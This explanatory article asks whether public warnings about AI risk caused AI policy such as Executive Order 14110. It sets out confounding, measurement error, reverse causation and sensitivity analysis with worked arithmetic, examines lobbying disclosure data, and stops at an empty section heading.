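# Did talk about AI risk change policy? Separating its effect from lobbying, incidents and reverse causation

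## What does it mean to say that talk about AI risk changed a policy?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and government action on AI have both grown since 2023. Researchers, company executives, campaigners and politicians have warned of harms ranging from biased hiring software to human extinction, while legislatures and governments have held hearings, issued orders and passed laws. Whether the warnings caused any of these official acts is a question of causal inference, the part of statistics and social science that distinguishes causes from correlations. The suspected cause is AI risk talk, meaning public statements, news coverage and advocacy about harms from AI. The suspected effect is a policy outcome, meaning a dated official act such as a hearing, bill, vote, law, order or enforcement step. The cause is hard to identify because AI lobbying, AI incidents and the abilities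 of AI models grew over the same years, so several explanations fit the rise in both talk and laws.

### The events of 2022 and 2023

A run of events over about twelve months shows the problem most clearly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 (Arlington Cardinal, 2023) and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute responded to GPT-4 within weeks (Fortune, 2023) with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm.

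In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Two weeks later, a one-sentence statement signed by Altman ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists other signatories, including the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two competing laboratories, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

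On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI safety, according to *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

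### Four explanations for the same dates

Warnings came before official acts, as one would expect if talk influenced officials, and some officials drew the connection themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, told Altman that the committee had invited him because he had been calling attention to AI's pitfalls. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an AI safety institute and repeated the extinction sentence almost word for word (The Independent, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear*, 2023).

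But companies with money at stake were also meeting policymakers. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately before the hearing. Biden questioned technology executives at several gatherings while his staff prepared the order, which built on voluntary commitments that companies had already made (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Leaders of ten AI companies met governments at Bletchley (UK government, 2023, *Safety Testing*). Private persuasion of this kind can shape a law with very little public alarm. For example, in Idaho in 2019, a trade body for bail insurers helped to draft the first US state law on algorithms that advise judges on pretrial release, which threatened the insurers' business (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*).

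On a third account, events changed policy, above all the arrival of the models. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said of the May hearing that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Boak and O'Brien that the president had seen fake images of himself and had heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of sound. On this account, the same events led to both the pause letter and the executive order, and neither caused the other.

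Another possibility is that officials and executives produced the talk themselves. The pause letter quoted OpenAI to support its demand. Altman, who ran the company whose product had caused the stir, signed the extinction statement and testified. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The 16 May hearing is a policy outcome, but it is also several hours of AI risk talk by senators and executives, so a researcher who lists talk and policy separately has to list it under both.

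None of these accounts excludes the others. Their shares may differ from one policy to the next.

### A comparison with what did not happen

To say that talk changed a policy is to compare the policy with its counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same policy had the talk been absent or weaker. For one policy, let Y(1) stand for the outcome given the talk that took place and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect of the talk on that policy is

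Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose Y is 1 if the president signs an AI order by the end of 2023 and 0 if he does not. Biden signed one, so Y(1), the outcome with talk about AI risk, is 1. If he would have signed without that talk, Y(0) is also 1 and the effect is zero, however often he heard the warnings. If he would not have signed without it, Y(0) is 0 and the effect is 1. Researchers can't observe Y(0), so they use a stand-in, such as an earlier year or a state where people talked less about AI. Identification refers to the assumptions under which the stand-in is good enough to determine the causal effect from the data.

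We can't assume the missing number is zero, because AI policy was already under way. Boak and O'Brien point out that by October 2023 the European Union had deliberated on its AI rules for more than two years and China had issued some. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), built on earlier federal documents, including a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. US state legislators had introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and her colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 65 percent of those who answered thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the figure is only a rough guide to what state legislators thought. Still, a study that credits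 the warnings of 2023 with every AI law passed since would probably count some laws that would have passed anyway.

The effect also depends on which talk one imagines away. Without the pause letter, GPT-4 would still exist, Hinton and Bengio would still be worried, and another document may well have taken the letter's place. A world with no public warnings at all, where hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of new technology appears and nobody voices a fear about it, is hard to picture and harder to find data for. A modest reduction in talk is easier to study. The date chosen matters too. If talk brought an order forward by a year, it had a large effect on whether there was an order by the end of 2023, but perhaps none on whether there was one by the end of 2025.

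News reporting tends to credit an influence on a policy without considering what would have happened in its absence. Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI, which Biden had watched at Camp David, had "helped inspire" the order. Reed, who watched it with him, made a more careful claim. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", Reed said, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden was already concerned and the order was already in preparation, so he might have signed the same text without seeing the film.

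### Confounders, mediators and reverse causation

A small diagram helps to distinguish the possibilities. It has "talk" on the left, "policy" on the right, and an arrow from talk to policy that represents the claim being tested.

A new AI model can be a confounder, something that affects both talk and policy and so creates a correlation between them even if talk has no effect on policy. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and it may also have prompted senators to hold a hearing that they would have held without the letter. How far this misleads a simple comparison depends on how strongly the new model affects both talk and policy. A company's commercial interest can also be a confounder, if it leads the company both to speak in public about risk and to lobby in private for rules that suit it.

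Talk about AI risk may change policy by raising officials' attention. Attention is then a mediator, a step on the path from talk to policy, and not a rival explanation of the policy, as a confounder would be. A researcher who mistakes one for the other will get the wrong answer. Lobbying can be hard to classify. If companies hire lobbyists because public alarm has made regulation likely, lobbying is a mediator. But if they would have hired lobbyists anyway, and their interests also influence the public debate, the same spending is a sign of a confounder.

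The last arrow runs from policy back to talk. It represents reverse causation, in which the talk comes from the policy process or the people in it. The British government convened the Bletchley summit, and journalists then wrote about it. A prime minister who has decided to found an institute also has a reason to quote a frightening claim about AI when he announces it. Showing that talk came before a policy is only weak evidence against reverse causation, because officials usually plan an act, and talk about it, well before its recorded date.

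### Agenda, content, votes and enforcement

"Talk changed AI policy" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often offered as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that talk put AI on the agenda, the set of problems that officials are spending time on. The organisers of the extinction statement asked for little more than this. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted their stated aim, which was to "open up discussion". A test of this claim would look at whether hearings and bills on AI became more frequent, or came sooner, than they otherwise would have, but not at what the bills contained.

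A claim about content is that a bill or order contains something it would have lacked without talk about AI risk. Similar wording doesn't prove this, because the idea may have come from elsewhere. The pause letter called for tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and Biden required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But Altman had also proposed a threshold in his testimony, though his was for capabilities. The letter also called for watermarking, and Biden ordered guidance on it, but Boak and O'Brien trace his interest in labelling to the danger of false images and sounds. The order did not include the letter's main demand, a pause.

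Changes to the content of the Idaho bill are easier to trace, because Jacobson and her colleagues followed the debate. Its supporters first argued that release algorithms could carry racial bias, and the draft required proof that a tool was free of it. When opponents disputed the bias, supporters argued for transparency instead. Legislators dropped the requirement but kept public access to the documents behind the tools, and the amended bill passed unanimously. Argument seems to have changed the bill's content, making the law weaker.

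A claim about votes is narrower still. It is about whether talk of AI risk led particular legislators to vote differently, and whether enough of them did to change the result. If a chamber voted unanimously, no single changed vote could have altered the result. This kind of claim doesn't apply to Biden's order, because Congress didn't vote on it.

The next stage is enforcement, when a policy starts to affect what companies and agencies do. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing required insurers to test their systems and report on them, but included no enforcement. Within days of revoking Biden's 2023 order, Trump issued another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), telling his officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. Even proof that talk about AI risk produced the 2023 order would not show how much of that order was still operating two years later.

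### The amount of talk and its framing

Talk about AI risk varies in volume (the number of articles, speeches and posts) and in framing (the harm or stake the speaker puts forward). The May hearing included nearly every framing. Hawley asked about manipulated elections and mentioned development in China. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor at New York University, described an AI system that had told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to deceive her parents. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. A researcher coding the transcript would have to decide whether to count that exchange as talk about catastrophe or about employment.

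The amount of talk about AI and its framing can have separate effects. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress from 2017 to early 2021, testing whether earlier changes in one group's messages helped predict later changes in the other's. Public attention to AI predicted later congressional attention. This was not true for discussion of AI's ethical implications, and the public's influence appeared only when people discussed the economic side. These results don't establish causation, since a news event that reached the public first and Congress later would produce the same pattern. Politicians' tweets are also not policy outcomes. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that talk about a harm will draw officials' attention to it.

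Framing may matter most for votes, because some harms divide the parties more than others. In the survey by Jacobson and her colleagues, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits; for personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53 and 48 percent. Colorado's insurance law, which its supporters presented as a remedy for discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans who had spoken against that law supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, where discrimination was one of several concerns. But the witnesses had also changed. Ten insurance associations had tried to stop or rewrite the earlier bill, while six academics supported the later one and only two witnesses opposed it, so comparing the two bills does not isolate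 the effect of framing.

Senator Richard Durbin told the May hearing that the Judiciary Committee had just passed four bills on the abuse of children through social media, all by unanimous roll call. That unanimity is a reason to expect talk about chatbots and children to change votes that talk about discrimination would not, but it doesn't show that such talk has changed any.

A study therefore has to test each framing against each kind of effect separately. Warnings of extinction might put AI on the agenda but have no influence on a bill about insurance prices. Talk of job losses might lead to money for retraining without affecting safety testing. Talk of rivalry with China could gain votes for guarding advanced models as a security matter but lose votes for any rule that legislators expect to slow American companies down. If a study combines all these framings into one count of AI coverage,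 opposing effects can cancel out, and the estimate may be near zero even though talk changed several policies.

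## How wrong can a simple comparison of talk and laws be?

Suppose a researcher picks one framing and one kind of effect, counts the news articles and official acts on AI in each month since the start of 2023, and finds more acts in the months with more articles. The researcher would usually then run a regression, which fits the straight line that best predicts policy activity from talk. The slope of that line is the estimated effect of talk. The estimate will be wrong if the researcher left out another cause of policy, measured that cause badly, or overlooked talk that policy activity had produced. *On making causal claims* (2010), a review of methods for social scientists, lists all of these among the faults that make an estimate "causally uninterpretable". Simple arithmetic shows how large the errors can get. The AI numbers used here are invented to keep the sums short.

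### Leaving out a cause

Call talk T, policy activity P, and events E, where events are new AI models and AI incidents. Put all of them on a standard scale, on which 0 is an average month and 1 is a month one standard deviation above average. Suppose the truth is

P = 0.1 × T + 0.5 × E + other influences,

where the other influences have nothing to do with talk or events. Events then matter five times as much as talk. Suppose also that talk and events have a correlation of 0.8, because people talk about AI when something has just happened.

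The researcher has no data on events and regresses P on T alone. In a month when talk is one unit higher, events are on average 0.8 units higher, which is what a correlation of 0.8 means on this scale. The slope therefore includes talk's own effect plus the effect of the events that came with it:

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The estimate is five times the true effect. The extra 0.4 is the missing cause's "impact times its imbalance", a mnemonic from *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020). The impact is the 0.5 by which events move policy, and the imbalance is the 0.8 by which events differ between months with more and less talk. Leaving events out biases the estimate unless one of these is zero, and the bias is as large in 4,000 months of data as in 40.

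The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose talk raises policy activity by 0.3, but companies, for unrelated reasons, tend to lobby harder against new rules in months with more talk. If that lobbying lowers policy activity by 0.4 and has a correlation of 0.75 with talk, the slope is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that talk had no effect.

### Measuring a cause badly

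The obvious remedy is to control for events in the regression, which means comparing months that had similar events but different amounts of talk. With an exact measure of events, the estimate would fall to the true 0.1, but nobody has one. Lists of incidents include only what somebody reported, and lists of model releases don't show how much each release alarmed officials. Lobbying records, another likely control, also have gaps.

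Suppose half the variation in the researcher's record of events is real and half is random noise. One might expect the control to remove half the error. It removes much less, for a reason that Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, set out in a formula. Talk already follows events closely. The square of 0.8 is 0.64, so talk accounts for 64 percent of the variation in events and leaves 0.36 of it for the control to capture. The noise has a variance of 1, as large as that of events themselves. Once talk is in the regression, the record therefore contributes 1.36 units of variation, of which 1 is noise. The share of the original error that survives is

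1 ÷ 1.36 = 0.735,

and the new estimate is

0.1 + 0.4 × 0.735 = 0.39.

The control has removed about a quarter of the error. The researcher can write that the result holds after controlling for events, but the estimate is still nearly four times too large. Even with a very good record, in which noise makes up only a tenth of the variation, the estimate would be 0.19.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) makes the same point with a simulation of 120 summer days. Heat led people both to buy ice cream and to go swimming, so ice cream sales had a correlation of 0.49 with deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which were 60 percent noise, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 runs of the simulation with the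 noisy ratings, ice cream sales appeared to be linked to drowning independently of heat 92 percent of the time.

Noise in the measure of talk has the opposite effect. If the researcher measures events exactly but half the variation in the talk measure is noise, the same formula gives an estimated effect of 0.03 instead of 0.1 for talk, and 0.56 instead of 0.5 for events. So when researchers put two rival causes in one regression and conclude that the one with the larger coefficient matters more, they may be picking the one with the better data. Articles, for example, are easier to count than incidents, and much easier to count than private meetings.

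Researchers usually add a control and see whether the estimate moves. In the example, it moves from 0.5 to 0.39, which many readers would find reassuring. Pei and colleagues recommend a check that is less affected by noise, which is to make the noisy record of events the outcome and regress it on talk. Random noise in an outcome makes the slope less precise but doesn't shrink it, so the regression still gives 0.8 on average, clearly showing that months with more talk also tend to have more events. The researcher still can't fix the problem, because the noisy record is the only control available.

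### When policy produces the talk

Now suppose that talk has no effect on policy at all. Instead, each unit of policy activity produces half a unit of talk, because journalists report on hearings and senators give speeches about their bills:

T = 0.5 × P + other talk.

Let P and the other talk each have a variance of 1 and no connection with each other. The slope from regressing P on T is their covariance (how far they move together) divided by the variance of T. The covariance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The variance of T is 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25. So the regression gives

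0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4,

when the true effect is zero.

In the general case, talk affects policy by an amount a and policy affects talk by an amount b. If the noise in both has the same variance, the regression gives

a + b(1 − ab) ÷ (1 + b²).

This simplifies a formula in lecture notes by Hess (2007), *Simultaneous Equation Regression and Causation*. In Hess's example, a is 0.1 and b is 2, and the regression gives 0.42. A better record of events would not reduce this error, because no third cause is involved.

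Both kinds of error also arise in studies of news. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg studied whether television coverage of foreign disasters led the US government to send aid. They point out that coverage and aid would go together even if coverage had no effect, because severe disasters attract both (a missing cause) and officials who already want to send aid may alert the press (feedback). How often officials and executives start the talk about AI is an empirical question, but the arithmetic shows that they need not start all of it to produce a large false effect.

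### Why it doesn't help that talk came first

Warnings that came before a law's recorded date could still have been a response to it, because officials begin work on a law well before that date.

Hess's notes include a short argument that turns this into numbers. Suppose legislators' work on AI has a variance of 1 and tends to persist, so that the correlation between one quarter's work and the next is 0.8. As before, each unit of that work produces half a unit of talk in the same quarter, other talk has a variance of 1, and talk has no effect on anything. A researcher who regresses next quarter's legislative work on this quarter's talk gets

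0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32.

Talk came first in every pair of observations, but it has no effect here. The estimate is positive because each quarter's policy work produced that quarter's talk and continued into the next quarter. Controlling for that work would solve the problem if the researcher could see it, but much of it is drafting and private negotiation. A record of bills and hearings measures it imprecisely, so controlling for that record would still leave some of the error.

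Talk and policy can also both respond to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company says in March that it will release a much more capable model in June. Columnists publish warnings in April, and a Senate committee schedules a hearing for July. The warnings came before the hearing, but the expected release may explain both. Because the warnings also came before the release, controlling for past releases would not account for this shared cause.

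Dating a policy by when it was signed adds to the error, because sponsors usually announce a bill months before the vote to attract attention. If a senator announces a bill in January and the governor signs it in September, a study will count eight months of talk as coming before the policy, even though much of that talk is about the bill. Dating the policy by the bill's introduction removes some of this error, but sponsors also speak to reporters and campaigners while they are still drafting.

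Timing still has some use as evidence. If officials demonstrably began work on a policy before a particular warning appeared, the warning didn't start that work, though it may have changed the policy's content.

### How strong would a missing cause have to be?

Researchers can't control for a cause they have no data on, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. Cinelli and Hazlett designed a version that needs only the figures in an ordinary table of regression results. They describe a missing cause by two percentages. The first is how much it accounts for of the variation in the suspected cause that the controls leave unexplained. The second is how much it accounts for of the variation in the outcome that the controls and the suspected cause leave unexplained.

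Their main summary figure is the robustness value. A missing cause that accounted for exactly this percentage of both would reduce the estimated effect to zero, and one that fell short on both could not. To calculate it, divide the estimate by its standard error (the typical size of the error from chance in the sample), and divide the result by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated). Call the answer f. Then

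robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Cinelli and Hazlett apply this to a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. On an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher than comparable people from the same village who were not injured. The estimate was 4.18 times its standard error, with 783 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9 percent. A sceptic might say that people in the centre of a village were both easier to hit and different in their politics, but would have to argue that these differences were large enough to account for the whole estimate.

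For comparison, Cinelli and Hazlett use gender, probably the strongest visible influence on whom the militia targeted. A missing cause as strong as gender would explain at most 1 percent of the remaining variation in injury and 12 percent in attitudes, too little to erase the result. A cause three times as strong would still leave about a third of the estimate. This argument depends on knowing how the attacks worked. The bombing was crude and the attackers knew little about individual villagers, so it is hard to think of a hidden trait that strongly determined who got hurt.

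In the invented AI data, if policy activity is also on the standard scale, talk alone accounts for a quarter of its variation, so the same calculation gives an f of 0.577 and a robustness value of 43 percent. Four-fifths of the estimate is error, even though the robustness value is three times the one for Darfur. Events account for 64 percent of the variation in talk, well above 43, but only 12 percent of the remaining variation in policy, well below it. The robustness value can't settle a mixed case like this, but the full formula recovers the error of 0.4. In a study of AI talk, it is easy to name a cause strongly related to talk, such as the release of GPT-4.

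Comparing a missing cause with a known one can also mislead. The half-noise record of events accounts for 32 percent of the variation in talk and about 3 percent of the remaining variation in policy, while true events account for 64 and 12 percent. If a researcher uses that record as the yardstick, a missing cause "no stronger than events" will seem much weaker than it is. The comparison can mislead even without noise. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated data with no true effect, one measured cause and one hidden cause of identical strength. The simple regression gave an effect of 0.5. Under the informal comparison that many earlier studies used, a hidden cause like the measured one would leave an effect of 0.31, when the correct answer was zero. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the controls are correlated with the missing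 cause. Controls for AI incidents would almost certainly be correlated with the capabilities of AI models.

Sensitivity analysis can't establish whether a missing cause exists. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to name a robustness value that counts as safe, and say that 15 percent would be little reassurance in a badly controlled study where nobody understands what determines the suspected cause. The method also assumes that the regression would be right with the missing cause included. When policy produces talk, including that cause doesn't fix the regression, so a high robustness value doesn't rule out bias from feedback.

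Formal sensitivity analysis is useful because it replaces "there could be something else" with a claim about size that people can dispute. Few researchers have adopted it. Cinelli and Hazlett found it in four of the 64 non-experimental papers with a clear causal strategy that three leading political science journals published in 2017.

### A few dozen laws

Even a researcher with perfect data on events would face another difficulty, which is that there are not many AI laws. A generous count of major AI laws and orders since 2023 might reach a few dozen. Suppose the researcher has 40 independent observations and the true effects are the same as before. On average, the possible regressions would come out like this:

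| What the regression includes | Estimated effect of talk (truth: 0.10) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Talk and a half-noise record of events | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Talk and an exact record of events | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Researchers conventionally call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimate from the correct regression, in the last row, is far below that threshold. The regression's statistical power, its chance of detecting the real effect of 0.1, is about 7 percent, compared with a 5 percent chance of a significant result if there were no effect. Raising the power to the customary 80 percent would take more than 1,400 observations, but only about 520 if talk and events were unrelated. The correlation of 0.8 raises the number because only months in which talk and events diverge help separate their effects,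 and such months are scarce.

The incorrect regressions would look more convincing. The estimate from talk alone is 3.6 times its standard error, and the estimate with the noisy control is 2.3 times. A researcher who chose a method by its statistical significance would choose the regression on talk alone, which is the worst of the methods.

Low power also distorts the significant results. With a standard error of 0.22, a positive estimate has to be about 0.45 or more to be statistically significant. If 100 researchers ran the correct regression on separate samples and published only their significant positive results, every published estimate would be more than four times too large. The null results would be no more informative, because a typical one would be compatible with anything from a moderate negative effect to a large positive one.

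One response is to count every bill in every state, not only the major laws. Over 36 months this gives 1,800 observations but only 36 different values for national talk about AI, because that talk reaches all fifty states in the same month. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts Cinelli and Hazlett's method to cases like this, where everyone in a group gets the same exposure, and works with each group's average outcome.

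The months aren't independent either. If talk and policy activity each have a correlation of 0.8 from one month to the next, 40 months of data contain about as much information on the link between them as 9 independent months would. And because both have risen since 2023, they would be correlated over that period whatever caused each to rise.

Minor bills may also have different causes from major laws, as the Idaho bail bill suggests, so an average over thousands of bills could be a poor guide to the few that matter most. More data of this kind would not remove the errors from missing causes, noise or feedback. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false results become more likely as samples grow, because a noisy control removes only part of a hidden cause, and even a small remainder can be detected in a large sample. With 1,800 independent observations and the half-noise record of events, the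 estimated effect of talk would still be 0.39, with a standard error of 0.02. It would look very precise but be almost four times too large.

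## What do lobbying records show, and what do they leave out?

Lobbying is one of the causes that a simple comparison of talk and laws leaves out, and it is better documented than most of the others. Organisations that lobby the US government, and the lobbying firms they hire, must report quarterly how much they spent or earned and which subjects they raised. Journalists and campaigners use these filings to estimate how much lobbying concerns AI, because filers don't have to state that amount.

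### What goes into a filing

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, a lobbying firm registers separately for each client and reports its income from that client. A company, trade group or charity with lobbyists on its own staff registers once and reports its lobbying expenses, including whatever it pays outside firms.

Small operations and people who lobby only occasionally are exempt from registering. Since January 2025, under guidance from the Clerk of the House, a firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists doesn't have to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. An employee generally doesn't count as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of her working time for a client, according to *Revisions to Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*,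 a summary of the rules by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Filings are due about three weeks after each quarter ends. The deadline for the first quarter of 2025 was 21 April, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2025). The Clerk and the Secretary of the Senate publish the filings and report false or incorrect ones to a federal prosecutor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*.

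Each filing gives a single total for the quarter, without dividing it among the issues lobbied on. The filer chooses general issue areas from a fixed list of codes, such as taxes, health, trade and defence, and describes the specific issues in a text box under each code. There is no code for AI, so filers choose a broader area and mention AI in the text box, as *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) explains. Filers also name the lobbyists who worked on each area and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but not the individual members of Congress.

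Anyone who wants a figure for AI lobbying therefore has to search the free text for keywords, then decide what to count in the filings that match.

### Counting lobbyists, pairs and clients

Tanglis and O'Grady did this for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation. They searched House records from 2020 to 2025 for AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres, along with a few related terms such as facial recognition. Ninety percent of the lobbyists they found in 2025 matched on AI itself. Their counts were roughly flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose steeply:

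| What they counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 | 237% |

Someone who lobbies on AI for five companies counts once in the first row and five times in the second. The number of lobbyist-client pairs grew faster than the number of lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7.

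Tanglis and O'Grady argue that this lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their counts can't show that, since Congress might have passed nothing even without it. The counts are easier to trust than the argument because anyone can repeat the search of public records.

Counts of AI lobbyists show how many lobbyists mention AI, but they show little about how hard anyone lobbies on it. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year, among twenty other subjects, counts the same as one who works on nothing else. By this measure Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists in 2025 (51) than Google (45), and Walmart had as many (28) as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of clients with the most AI lobbyists.

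Some of the growth may also be relabelling. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by 1,036. At least 1,202 of the added AI lobbyists were therefore existing lobbyists who began to mention AI, or replacements for people who had not mentioned it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* quotes Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, as saying that "every client has AI embedded now". A bank that has lobbied on credit scoring for a decade, for example, may now describe the same work as AI.

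If public talk about AI leads lobbyists to write "AI" on their forms, measured lobbying will rise with the talk even when actual lobbying doesn't. This error is worse than the random noise in the earlier arithmetic because it is correlated with the talk.

Counts also differ for recent years. The Financial Times found more than 500 organisations lobbying on AI in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Tanglis and O'Grady's count of clients rose by a quarter between 2024 and 2025. Both could be right if the growth came late in 2025, or if much of it came from data centres. But a study of those months could find that lobbying had levelled off or was still growing, depending on which count it used.

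### Counting dollars

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, added up the income that lobbying firms reported on filings that matched a list of keywords. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million. The fourth quarter accounted for $37.2 million, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The total includes the whole fee from a filing even if it mentions AI only once. The keywords are broad and include robotics, big data and smart glasses.

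These choices make the total too high, but leaving out the filings of companies that lobby for themselves makes it too low. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying, of which about $772,000 went to outside firms, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) puts the two companies' totals at $1.56 million and $1.02 million. A count of outside firms' income therefore misses about two-thirds of the three companies' spending.

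The estimates aren't consistent over time either. Oprysko, using a later Bloomberg Government analysis, put AI lobbying income in the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 percent on the year before. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37.2 million at the end of 2025. The keywords or the coverage probably changed. Joining the two analyses into one series would show a jump of over 40 percent in a single quarter, much of which might come from the change of method.

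Many news stories use each company's total lobbying expenses rather than keywords. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported their highest figure yet for July to September 2026, at $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The table compares third quarters, in millions of dollars. Earlier figures come mostly from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the rest from PYMNTS and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

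| Company | Third quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Apple | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | just over 1 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | under 0.4 | under 1 | 1.53 |

Meta's lobbying spending rose by 16 percent in three years, and Anthropic's rose perhaps fortyfold. A study that tracked only Meta, the biggest spender, would find that lobbying hardly changed as talk about AI grew, while one that tracked the AI laboratories would find both rising together. Neither measure covers only lobbying on AI risk. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also worked on child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

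Even a total of three companies' lobbying spending can be wrong. The latest figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Filers may count expenses by the Disclosure Act's definitions or by the tax code's, and Nvidia used the tax code's. That makes Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the other two companies', but it doesn't explain why adding the same three figures would give two different totals. POGO may have counted some spending twice by adding the income that outside firms reported from these companies, which the companies' own totals should already include.

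Secondhand figures need checking as well. PYMNTS gave OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 as $1.8 million. But Munis gives $560,000 for the first quarter, and UA.News notes that OpenAI spent no more than $1 million in any quarter before 2026, so the half-year total could not have been more than $1.56 million.

### One filing, worked through

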